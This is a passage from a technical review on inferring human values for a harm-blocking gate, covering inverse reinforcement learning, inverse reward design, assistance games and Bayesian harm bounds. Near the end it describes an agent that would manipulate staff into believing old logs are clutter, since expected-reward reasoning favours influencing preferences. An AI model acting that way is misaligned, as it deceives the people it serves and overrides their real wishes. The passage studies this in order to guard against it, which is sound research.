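Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions available there, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts future rewards. A neural network produces a mean and a spread for each Q-value, and the correlations between Q-values. Variational inference fits the network to the demonstrations.

The researchers tested the method, QVIRL, on 100 small grids with random rewards, using five short demonstrations for each. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time. Those of an earlier variational method, AVRIL, contained it only 52% of the time, so AVRIL was badly overconfident. QVIRL also learned two Atari games from screen pixels and 20 demonstrations each. It scored 19.7 at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders, close to the scores of a leading method that keeps no posterior (20.0 and 740).

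Calibration of this kind is the main benefit a Bayesian learner could have for a gate, because a predicted probability of harm is only as good as the probabilities used to compute it. However, the demonstrators were simulated and followed the softmax model exactly. The test shows that QVIRL approximates the posterior well on small grids, but it doesn't show that the posterior would be right about people.

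QVIRL's approximation was also less accurate for improbable reward functions. Bajgar and colleagues scored policies by their average return in the worst 10% of cases under a near-exact posterior, on a scale where random behaviour under the true reward scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 100. A cautious policy derived from that posterior scored 62, while policies derived from QVIRL scored about 50, whether cautious or not. In the log folder case, this part of the posterior matters most because only an improbable hypothesis predicts harm.

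### Choosing which demonstrations to request

Waiting for people to reveal their values through everyday behavior is slow, so a system can instead choose a situation and ask a person to show what they would do in it. One older rule is to request demonstrations wherever the person's next action is hardest to predict. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how this can fail. They added a "jail" square to a small grid, which no one can leave and where no action is better than any other. Because the person's actions there are unpredictable, a system following the rule requested every demonstration from the jail and learned nothing. In an office, such a system might keep asking people to show which of two identical printers they would use.

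Their own rules are to request the demonstration with the highest *expected information gain*, the average amount by which a demonstration should reduce uncertainty about the reward or about the learner's mistakes. In the grid with the jail, both versions learned an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

For the version that targets mistakes, the researchers prove an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed to learn a policy that is *probably approximately correct*, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ its expected return is within ε of the best possible. This is the first such bound for demonstrators who make mistakes, but it is very loose. For a grid of 100 squares with four moves and δ = 0.1, it exceeds two billion demonstrations unless the prior already rules out many possibilities. In an experiment on a 100-square grid, a variant of the rule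 that concentrates on squares the learner is likely to visit met the standard with ε = δ = 0.1 after 50 demonstrations. The proof also assumes a finite world, known dynamics and a known β, so it doesn't yet apply to a setting like an office.

### Treating a written objective as evidence

People also say what they want, for instance by writing an objective for the agent. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that the agent should treat such an objective as evidence of what its designer wants, not as the definition of it, and should interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

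Suppose a manager gives the office agent the objective of freeing up space without touching current projects, and has tried this objective only on folders of temporary files. A manager who needed the old logs could have written the same objective, because it works equally well on temporary files. The objective is therefore equally likely whether or not people need the logs, so the probability that they do stays at 0.2. If the manager had tried the objective on folders of logs and been satisfied with the result, the missing rule about logs would be evidence that nobody needs them.

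The formal model scores a course of events ξ by counting its features, φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on grass, and multiplying each count by a weight. Let w be the weights the designer really wants, v the weights the designer writes down, and M the world model of the situations the designer has in mind. Then:

P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β × E[w · φ(ξ)])

The expectation is over what the machine would do in M if it pursued v. A designer is therefore more likely to write an objective that produces good behaviour, by the designer's real standards, in the situations the designer considered. This is the same softmax model, applied to choosing an objective instead of an action.

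Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over w. Computing it exactly would require summing over every objective the designer could have written and solving a planning problem for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it either by sampling a limited number of objectives or by applying inverse reinforcement learning as if the designer had given β demonstrations of the behaviour that v produces.

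### The Lavaland experiment

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the idea under four conditions in Lavaland, a simulated grid in which a robot should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, which the robot should also avoid but the designer had not thought of.

| Condition | What the robot observes | Why the written reward fails |
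|---|---|---|
| Side effect | The terrain type, including lava | It has no reliable weight for lava |
| Reward hacking | Readings from two sensors that always agreed on the designer's map | Lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers for each square | The designer fitted it to examples of grass, dirt and target only |
| Classifier | A label of grass, dirt or target, computed from the 50 numbers | The classifier has no label for lava |

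Robots that inferred a posterior and planned cautiously entered lava much less often than robots that took the written reward literally. They avoided lava reliably in the first two conditions. They also avoided it in the raw-observation condition, even though neither the designer nor the robot had any concept of lava. All methods did much worse with the classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as the target before the robot could evaluate it.

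To avoid the lava, the robot needed a cautious way of planning as well as the posterior. If two equally probable reward functions give lava weights of −10 and +10, the average is zero, and a robot that maximises expected reward will take any shortcut across it. The Lavaland robot instead sampled reward functions from the posterior and chose the route with the best worst-case score. Taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole route, which requires a single sampled reward function to be pessimistic about every dangerous terrain at once.

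A worst-case rule also needs a point of comparison, since the zero of a reward scale is arbitrary. If doing nothing scores zero under every reward function, the robot does nothing whenever each alternative scores below zero under at least one sampled reward function. In Lavaland, comparing routes with typical behaviour on the designer's map worked best, probably because the test maps were so similar to that map.

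The robot's caution in unfamiliar situations is a strength that could be built into a gate, but it also rules out good surprises. The researchers note that the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava. The method also relies on a prior that gives weight to a reward function close to the true one. The designers in the experiment were simulated, and the model assumes that their errors are not systematic.

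*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) tries to replace some of this caution with questions that ask the designer to choose between reward functions. In the paper's example, Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her assistant correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight, so she never notices that she forgot to mention overnight flights. The system then offers her two reward functions that ignore stopovers. One would choose a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the second, which reveals the missing preference. All the questions concern a single training environment, so the answers can't show how much weight to give something absent from it, such as lava.

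Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, addressed this by asking about batches of new environments as the agent meets them. In simulation, the method identified the true reward function after 10 to 30 answers, or about 40 when new features kept appearing. The single-environment method came close after about 50 answers but never fully identified it. Liampas also combined the questions with cautious planning and found that the agent often gave up a lot of reward while it was still unsure, a problem known as *blindness to success*. Both projects used simulated answers and simple tasks.

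### Assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as acting alone while a machine watches. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out that this leaves out teaching. For example, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible won't show a watching robot where the spare coffee is. They proposed treating the person and the machine as players in one game, which researchers now call an *assistance game*. Both players receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function.

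One of their examples shows why a person might choose a worse action in order to teach. A person values each paperclip at θ points and each staple at 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, a person acting alone would make two paperclips. The robot would infer that θ is above 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 points. If the person instead makes one of each, their own two items are worth 0.04 points less, but the robot infers that the two kinds are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50 points. People who know that a gate is learning from them may do the same, for instance by restoring a log only to show that logs matter. A likelihood model built for people acting alone would then lead to wrong inferences about what they value.

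Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the players can do as well as possible when the machine acts only on the current state and its posterior over the reward function, without the full history. The machine's uncertainty about the reward function can also give it a reason to let a person overrule it. Finding the best strategies still took a great deal of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced that computation exponentially by using the fact that the person already knows the reward function, and dropped the requirement that the person act rationally. Even so, the games in earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals.

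In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) solved a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An assistant helps a person build a house in an environment based on the video game Minecraft, but only the person can see the plan. Each correct change to a block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing because most of its early guesses about the house were wrong and lost points.

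AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. A neural network reads the history and predicts which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. It also suggests actions for the assistant and estimates how well the task will go from there. A tree search uses these outputs to simulate different courses of action before the assistant acts. A gate needs much the same parts, but it would use them to check actions, while AssistanceZero uses them to select actions. With a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158, while the best version of PPO built 7%.

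The assistant trained with a simulated person, so the researchers compared several ways of simulating one. They had recordings of five people building houses. The table gives each model's error in predicting those people's actions when they built alone, and how much of a house the model had finished after three minutes.

| Model of the person | Prediction error (cross-entropy) | House finished after 3 minutes |
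|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward, with softmax-like noise (PPO) | 12.23 | 79% |
| Maximises reward by planning (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 82% |
| Imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 9% |
| Imitates the recordings and plans | 1.98 | 26% |
| Real people | – | 25% |

The models that only maximised reward were poor predictors and built far faster than people do. A gate that relies on the softmax model alone may therefore predict people poorly. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their final assistant with the model that combines imitation and planning.

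In a later test with real people, participants built the same house alone and with different assistants. On a five-point scale, they rated the helpfulness of the AssistanceZero assistant at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper and 4.0 for a human expert. The AssistanceZero assistant significantly reduced the number of actions participants needed. It also learned from corrections. When a participant broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it removed others like them.

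This is good evidence that a machine can act usefully on uncertain beliefs about an enormous number of goals. But the goals all came from one collection of houses. Players can also remove a misplaced block, so the study didn't test how such an assistant would handle an action that nobody can undo.

### Asking where the answer matters

An office has no fixed list of goals like the collection of houses, so Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) represent goals as ordinary sentences in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*. Their system extracts candidate goals from a conversation, ranks them using simulated users, and revises the probability distribution over them as people change their minds.

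A machine that holds such a distribution can work out which questions are worth asking. The *value of information* of a question is how much its answer is expected to improve the decision that follows. Suppose the threshold for the log folder is 0.01, so the gate refuses the deletion because its probability of harm is 0.02. If the machine asks whether anyone needs the logs, there is a 60% chance that the answer is "no", which would bring the probability of harm to zero and allow the deletion. Asking which department wrote the logs might remove more uncertainty overall, but it has no value if the gate would make the same decision whatever the answer.

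*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language-model agents. In the paper's system, REVOIR, a language model proposes several possible intentions behind a request and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates answers to possible questions and asks one only if the expected benefit outweighs the burden on the user.

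In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained specifically to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an agent that always asked. Reasoning models didn't develop this skill by thinking for longer. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very little clarification at its higher reasoning settings. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) takes a related approach, examining how to train assistants to ask for clarification without exceeding the effort users choose to spend.

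The users in REVOIR's tests were simulated, and language models supplied both the candidate intentions and their weights. In the test with ambiguous questions, REVOIR kept only five candidates at a time, so it could easily miss an unlikely but important intention. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer, because acting and then accepting a correction was often better than asking first. For the log folder, acting first would be reasonable only if a backup survived the deletion.

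## What human behaviour cannot reveal about values

To learn whether people need the old logs, the gate had to assume a link between what people want and what they do, such as the softmax model. Behaviour alone can't show that this link is right. If a learner tries to infer both the link and the values from the same behaviour, it can't rule out any set of values. Assuming a slightly wrong link may also lead it to infer the wrong values.

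### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the result of a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner includes all of the person's skill, habits and biases. It turns R into a policy π = p(R), which specifies what the person does in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the whole policy and how the world works, so the learner can predict everything the person will do and learns nothing by watching for longer.

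Armstrong and Mindermann first prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. Their one-line proof chooses the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. For example, a worker who restores an old log may want the logs kept and plan well, or may want every log destroyed and plan terribly. Both accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

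Their second result concerns *regret*, the reward an agent loses by following its policy instead of the best one for the true reward function. It applies a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues. If every reward function is still possible, then whatever policy π the agent follows:

max Reg(π, R) over all R ≥ ½ × max Reg(π′, R) over all π′ and R

Suppose keeping the logs and deleting them can each be worth anything from −1 to 1. An agent that always keeps them, or always deletes them, could have a regret of 2, the largest possible. Choosing by coin toss limits the expected regret to 1, and no policy can guarantee less. These are worst-case figures, and the reward functions that produce them may be unlikely. To do better, the learner needs a prior that makes some combinations of planner and reward function less probable than others.

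### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. One way to measure simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the explanation. A prior based on this measure halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that this prior favours absurd explanations. The table compares a sensible account of the worker with its exact opposite and three degenerate accounts.

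| Account | Reward function | Planner | Does losing the logs matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Values logs that people need | Fairly competent, with some biases | Yes, if people need them |
| Indifferent | Zero for everything | Outputs the policy whatever the reward | No |
| Greedy | 1 for each action in the policy, 0 for any other | Picks the highest immediate reward | Not in itself |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for each action in the policy, 0 for any other | Picks the lowest immediate reward | Not in itself |
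| Opposite | The sensible one with its sign reversed | The sensible one, but reverses the sign of its input | Yes, losing them is good |

In any account that fits the behaviour, running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. A few more lines of code turn that policy into any of the three degenerate accounts, so each is at most a few lines longer than the simplest account that fits. The opposite account differs from the sensible one only by two minus signs that cancel out, so these two are also nearly the same length.

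These are theorems, but they depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account takes one symbol and the others take millions. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if the constructions above add at most c bits, for some small c. Ordinary programming languages seem to meet this condition, but nobody has a general definition of a reasonable language.

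The last step, that the sensible account is longer than the degenerate ones, is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account must specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and the same person may answer differently if the questions are reordered.

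Critics reply that this shows only that the sensible account is complex. They argue that the degenerate accounts are complex too, because they contain the whole policy, and that the way a mind really works might be the shortest way to generate its behaviour. They add that the same argument would count against physics, because someone could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens.

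The objection to the conjecture is a good one, but it doesn't rule out the opposite account, which stays within c bits of the sensible one. If the two minus signs add 10 bits, for example, the prior makes the opposite account about a thousand times less probable, but that figure comes from the choice of language, not from evidence about people.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't solve the problem either. A prior that also penalises long computations still favours the indifferent account, whose planner takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex rules out the three degenerate accounts but allows others that split the complexity more evenly.

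### Assumptions that would help

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, assumptions about what people want or how they plan that no observation can establish. The softmax model is one. It excludes the indifferent and opposite accounts because, under softmax, the first would produce random behaviour and the second would produce different choices. But it doesn't exclude the greedy account, in which the worker likes pressing the restore button. The gate in the running example avoids that account only because its builder limited it to two hypotheses, that people need the logs or that they don't.

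*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal, assumes that people have simple goals and pursue them fairly competently. It measures a person's competence by how rarely a random policy would do better at the goal. By this measure, the worker would be extremely bad at destroying logs, which makes the opposite account improbable. The greedy account makes the worker perfectly competent, but its goal is about as complex as the whole policy. The result depends on how much weight competence gets relative to simplicity, which the proposal leaves to experiments. The proposal also notes that people may be poor at pursuing the goals they would endorse. In that case, the method could return a simple goal that nobody endorses.

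*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences are enough for a learner to start understanding psychology papers, novels and everything else people have written about their motives. In the pessimistic one, biases and preferences don't form separate categories. Armstrong argues that the anchoring bias, which the social security experiment demonstrated, is formally very similar to a taste. In this scenario, a learner would sort the labelled examples correctly but make large mistakes elsewhere, and greater intelligence wouldn't correct them.

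Information about how a person reaches a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Alice has a strong hand, Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The call fits both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites. The steps of Alice's reasoning would show which is right, but only to someone who knows what each step refers to.

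### When the model of choice is slightly wrong

A gate that assumes a standard model of choice avoids most of the absurd accounts, but the model will never describe people exactly. Suppose the worker restores logs from habit, with probability 0.8 whether or not anyone needs them. The restore is then no evidence, and the correct posterior stays at 0.2. A learner that treats the restore as a choice uses the earlier likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.3 and computes a posterior of 0.4. Its estimate of the probability of harm from the deletion is then 0.02 instead of 0.01, so a gate with a threshold of 0.015 would raise a false alarm.

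More data makes this error worse. If the worker restores logs five times and the learner treats each restore as a separate choice, the learner becomes 97% sure that people need the logs. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports simulations in which the posterior converges on the chooser's true preferences, but the learner in those simulations had the right model of how the chooser decides.

Good predictions don't show that the inferred values are right. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) studies language models that were supposed to act on known preferences. A model that estimated both their preferences and their decision flaws generally predicted new choices better than one that assumed they pursued the intended preferences perfectly. Yet the estimated preferences differed from the intended ones. The language models may have acted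 on different preferences, or the estimates may partly reflect a decision flaw that the researchers didn't model.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in its assumptions a learner can tolerate if it has unlimited data. A learner that assumes the person chooses perfectly can tolerate none. A learner that assumes the softmax model still identifies the best policies as long as the person's most likely action is always the best one and no action has a probability of zero. The habitual worker breaks this condition, because restoring is the most likely action even when nobody needs the logs. To rank all policies correctly, the softmax learner can be wrong only about the rationality parameter β.

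The theorem concerns the ranking of policies after unlimited data, so it doesn't conflict with the earlier calculation, in which changing β moved the posterior from 0.2 to as much as 0.6. A gate has limited data and compares a probability with a threshold, so β can affect its decision.

None of the standard models tolerates an error in how much people discount future rewards or in how actions affect the world. A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), examines how bad the results of a small error can be. It defines a distance between reward functions that is 0 if they rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. It proves that if the discount or the dynamics are even slightly wrong, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between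 the inferred and true reward functions.

Suppose a worker can delete a folder straight away or check the archive first, which takes one extra step. Now suppose we change the worker's reward function by adding 990 points for going to the archive and subtracting 1,000 points from the next step. If the discount γ is 0.99, the two changes cancel, because 0.99 × 1,000 = 990, and the worker behaves as before. If γ is 0.98, the penalty is worth only 980 points, so the changes make checking first 10 points more attractive. Larger amounts could reverse any preference between the two options. A learner that assumes γ is 0.99 can't tell the original reward function from the changed one, although the two can lead to different behaviour at 0.98.

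Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny change in the observed behaviour can correspond to an almost opposite reward function. Under the softmax model, someone who very slightly likes old logs and someone who very slightly dislikes them both act nearly at random, so their behaviour is almost the same.

These theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that typical errors are large. One strange pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee, and a prior that excludes huge offsetting rewards might restore it, provided the prior still includes the true reward function. A longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), cites an experimental study in which wrong models of choice caused large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved. That suggests more realistic models are worth building,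 even without a guarantee.

### Options the person did not have

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye. The shopper never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

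The researchers measured the effect of such mistakes in simulated grids, where a robot learned from a demonstrated route how a person felt about lava and about taking longer. The loss was how much worse the robot did than it would have if it had known the person's real options. The median loss was zero for every type of mistake, because the robot often chose an equally good route anyway. The average loss was 0.23 when the robot's list of the person's options contained all the real ones plus a better one that the person didn't have. When the list included a better option but left out some of the real ones, the average rose to 2.06, and the worst single loss was 24.7.

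In the worst cases, the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted. In one example, the person could choose only between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. Of the routes on the robot's list, this one was the longest and crossed the most lava, so the robot concluded that the person wanted as much lava and delay as possible. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, which makes this outcome less likely. But a long list can also lead to errors, as in the peanut example, where the robot mistakenly included an option that the shopper hadn't noticed.

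An error of this kind can make a gate less cautious. Suppose the first worker's restore was a real choice, so the posterior probability that people need the logs is 0.4, the probability of harm is 0.02, and a gate with a threshold of 0.01 correctly refuses the deletion. A second worker then opens the archive and leaves the log there. The model treats this as a choice, with a probability of 0.2 if people need the logs and 0.7 if they don't. The posterior falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.42) = 0.16 and the probability of harm to 0.008, so the gate allows the deletion. But the second worker didn't have permission to restore files, so leaving the log there was the only option. The correct probability of harm is still 0.02, and the gate may have allowed a harmful deletion.

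### People who disagree

So far, we have interpreted the 0.4 as if everyone had the same needs. Suppose instead that the gate assigns probability 1 to exactly 40% of the staff needing the logs. If there is no backup, the deletion will certainly hurt some of them. The probability of harm is 0.05 if harm means that *anyone* loses something they need, and zero if it means that *most* people do. The earlier figure of 0.02 is now the chance that a randomly chosen member of staff loses something they need. No amount of observation can show which definition is right, so the people who write the safety specification have to choose one.

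A learner that combines everyone's behaviour into a single reward function implicitly chooses how to weigh different people's values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about reward models trained on many people's comparisons of two answers. The resulting score depends on whom the developers sampled and how they combined the comparisons, so it isn't a neutral measure of "human preference".

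Sometimes no single score can represent people's choices. In a constructed example from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), evaluators prefer answer b to answer d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, so any set of scores must get at least one comparison wrong. Fitting the standard model to these choices gives one group of answers a lower average score than the rest, even though a measure computed directly from the preferences favours that group.

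*Finding Goals in the World Model* treats combining several people's preferences as "not too hard" and focuses on one person. Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's essay, expects that combining them will also require strong normative assumptions. The log folder supports Martin's view, because even if we know exactly what each person needs, the probability of harm can still be anywhere from 0 to 0.05.

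### Preferences that change

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites research showing that preferences differ between countries and between men and women, and may change over time. Some apparent changes in preference only reflect a change in circumstances. Someone who wants old logs during an audit and ignores them otherwise may have one stable preference that depends on whether there is an audit. A gate can represent this by including audits in its world model.

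Changes that the system itself causes are harder to deal with. An office agent told to free up disk space could keep telling people that old logs are clutter. If they stop restoring logs, the learner will infer that nobody needs them, and the gate will approve the deletion. Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example, in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they really like the products.

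An agent that maximises expected reward may have a reason to influence people in this way. Suppose it assigns 1% probability to the hypothesis that whatever people want after its influence is what they really want. Leaving them alone is worth 10 points under every hypothesis. Influencing them is worth 1,000 points if the hypothesis is true, because the new preferences are very easy to satisfy, and 5 points if it is false. The expected value of influencing them is about 15 points, so the agent does it despite being 99% sure that the hypothesis is false. A gate would block the action if its safety specification counted this influence as harm, since the predicted probability of harm would be 0.99.

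Such a specification is hard to write. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an agent overrides people's preferences when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour serves their reward function badly. They acknowledge that, by this definition, an agent also overrides people's preferences by failing to make them perfectly rational. Another option is to judge outcomes by what people wanted before the agent influenced them. The agent then gains nothing by manipulating them, but this also ignores changes of mind that had a good reason, such as when the agent showed people that the logs were duplicates.

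### Reducing and detecting the errors

A builder who suspects a particular bias can include it as a hypothesis. Suppose the gate assigns a probability of 0.5 to the worker restoring logs out of habit. One restore then raises the posterior from 0.2 to 0.27 instead of 0.4. The posterior never rises above one third, however many logs the same worker restores, because habit explains the restores as well as a real need does. Researchers have built similar models of people who overvalue immediate rewards or avoid risk, but each model covers only a bias that somebody thought to include.

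A learner could instead try to learn people's biases from data. According to Skalse and Abate, researchers who learned a model of how people choose and the reward function in separate steps found serious practical difficulties. If the learner infers both at once from the same behaviour, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems apply again.

Using more than one kind of evidence can separate some biases from preferences. Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the same preferences shape both, any difference must come from something else, such as a bias that affects only one. The habitual worker might say, when asked, that nobody has used the logs for years. But the comparison would not reveal a bias that affects both. If everyone in the office wrongly believes that the backups always work, they will delete logs carelessly and approve of deleting them.

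Finally, the gate can check whether any of its hypotheses explains what people do. Freedman and colleagues point out that if a person picks an option the robot had ruled out, the robot's list of possible options is wrong and it should fall back on a safe default. Behaviour that is very improbable under every hypothesis is also a warning. If the worker had 20 chances to restore a log, the probability of taking every one would be about 1% if people needed the logs and far lower if they didn't. A single restore from habit would not trigger this check, because it is quite likely under both hypotheses.

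The check also weakens as the set of reward functions grows. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability fits the softmax model exactly under some reward function. With no restriction on reward functions, the check could never detect a wrong model of choice, however much behaviour the gate observed. The builder has to restrict the set enough that some behaviour would fit no reward function in it, while keeping the one that people really have.

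## Bounding the chance of harm when the true model is unknown

The 0.02 figure for the log folder is a weighted average over four hypotheses, at most one of which is true. Three predict no harm, and the fourth predicts certain harm. The average is a good guide only if the weights are right, and the weights depend on a chosen prior. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an upper limit on the probability of harm under the true hypothesis, without knowing which hypothesis that is.

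The "oracle" in the title is a system that can supply the posterior and the probability of harm under each hypothesis. The paper assumes this system exists and examines what a gate could guarantee by using it, though building the oracle is probably the harder problem.

### The most cautious plausible hypothesis

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues introduce their idea with a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory about the world, all the theories fit the evidence equally well, and one unknown member is right. Averaging their predictions gives every member equal weight, so it can underestimate the probability of harm. If nine members predict no harm and the tenth predicts certain harm, the average is 0.1, but the true probability is 1 if the tenth member is right. Using the highest prediction avoids underestimating the probability, because the highest prediction is always at least as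 high as the correct member's.

*CIVeX* (2026), which presents a verifier for language agents, applies similar reasoning to a list of causal graphs, diagrams of which variables influence which. The verifier calculates a cautious estimate of the action's benefit under each graph and runs the action only if no estimate is negative. If the true graph is on the list, a harmful action can run only if the estimate for that graph is too high, so the probability of running a harmful action is no higher than the error rate allowed for a single graph, however long the list is. This probability is measured across all proposed actions, including those the verifier blocks. With a limit of 5%, a verifier that ran one action in ten could therefore comply even if half of the actions it ran were harmful.

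A system that always relied on its most pessimistic theory would approve very few actions, since it's usually possible to think of a theory in which an action ends badly. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues therefore take each theory's posterior probability into account, using one method when the observations are independent and another when they aren't.

### Independent observations

Suppose the gate learns about backups from restore tests on randomly chosen folders, so the observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution. The paper's first results assume that the hypotheses can be listed one by one, that no two predict the same distribution, and that the true one has a prior above zero. Under these conditions, the posterior of the true hypothesis approaches 1 as the data grow.

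Each observation multiplies the odds of the true hypothesis h* against a rival h by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to that observation. On average, this raises the log odds by KL(h* ‖ h), the divergence used earlier to compare distributions. Suppose 99% of restores succeed and a rival hypothesis predicts 90%. Starting from even odds, the log odds take about 97 tests on average to reach the equivalent of 1,000 to 1. If the rival predicts 98%, they take about 2,200.

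To check an action a, the gate finds the hypothesis h̃ with the highest value of

P(h | D) × P(harm | h, a)

and uses that hypothesis's predicted probability of harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove that from some point onwards

P(harm | h*, a) ≤ P(harm | h̃, a)

The proof relies on the true hypothesis eventually having the highest posterior. If the comparison above then selects a different hypothesis, that hypothesis must predict a higher probability of harm than the true one does, because its posterior is lower. If the comparison selects the true hypothesis, the two sides of the bound are equal.

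For the log folder, the product is zero for the three hypotheses that predict no harm and 0.02 for the fourth. The gate therefore uses the fourth hypothesis, sets the probability of harm to 1 and blocks the deletion.

The rule can give odd results before enough data has arrived. Suppose the most likely hypothesis, with a weight of 0.57, gave harm a probability of 0.04 instead of zero, perhaps because restores sometimes fail. The product of the two would be 0.0228, which is higher than 0.02, so the gate would use this hypothesis's harm probability of 0.04. With a threshold of 0.05, it would now allow the deletion, even though the only change was an increase in one hypothesis's probability of harm.

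The theorem doesn't rule this out because it applies only once the true hypothesis has the highest posterior, and it doesn't specify how much data that takes. As the restore example shows, the amount depends on how closely the rival hypotheses resemble the true one. The researchers note that further assumptions, such as a common limit on how much the evidence from each observation varies, would yield a convergence rate. Without them, a gate can't be used to check whether there is enough data for the guarantee to apply.

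### Observations that depend on the past

An office's records aren't independent of each other. A deletion today changes what people can restore tomorrow, and an agent chooses its actions partly based on what it has seen. So each hypothesis here is a probability distribution over whole sequences of observations. The posterior of the true hypothesis may never approach 1, because another hypothesis can make identical predictions from some point onwards, but it is unlikely to fall far below its prior.

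To prove this, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues follow the quantity W = 1/P(h* | D), which rises when the true hypothesis loses weight. Let M(z) be the average probability that the hypotheses give to the next observation z, weighted by their posteriors. Bayes' rule then gives

new W = W × M(z) / P(z | h*)

The observation comes from h*, so the expected value of the new W is the sum of P(z | h*) × W × M(z) / P(z | h*) over every z that h* allows. The factors of P(z | h*) cancel, leaving W times a sum of M(z). That sum is at most 1 because M is a probability distribution. W therefore never increases on average, which makes it a *supermartingale*.

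The paper compares W to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. Suppose you buy the stock and plan to sell it if its price ever reaches 20 times what you paid. If the probability of that were above 5%, you would make a profit on average, so it must be 5% or less. *Ville's inequality* states this in general. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(h* | D) ≥ δ × P(h*) at every point in time

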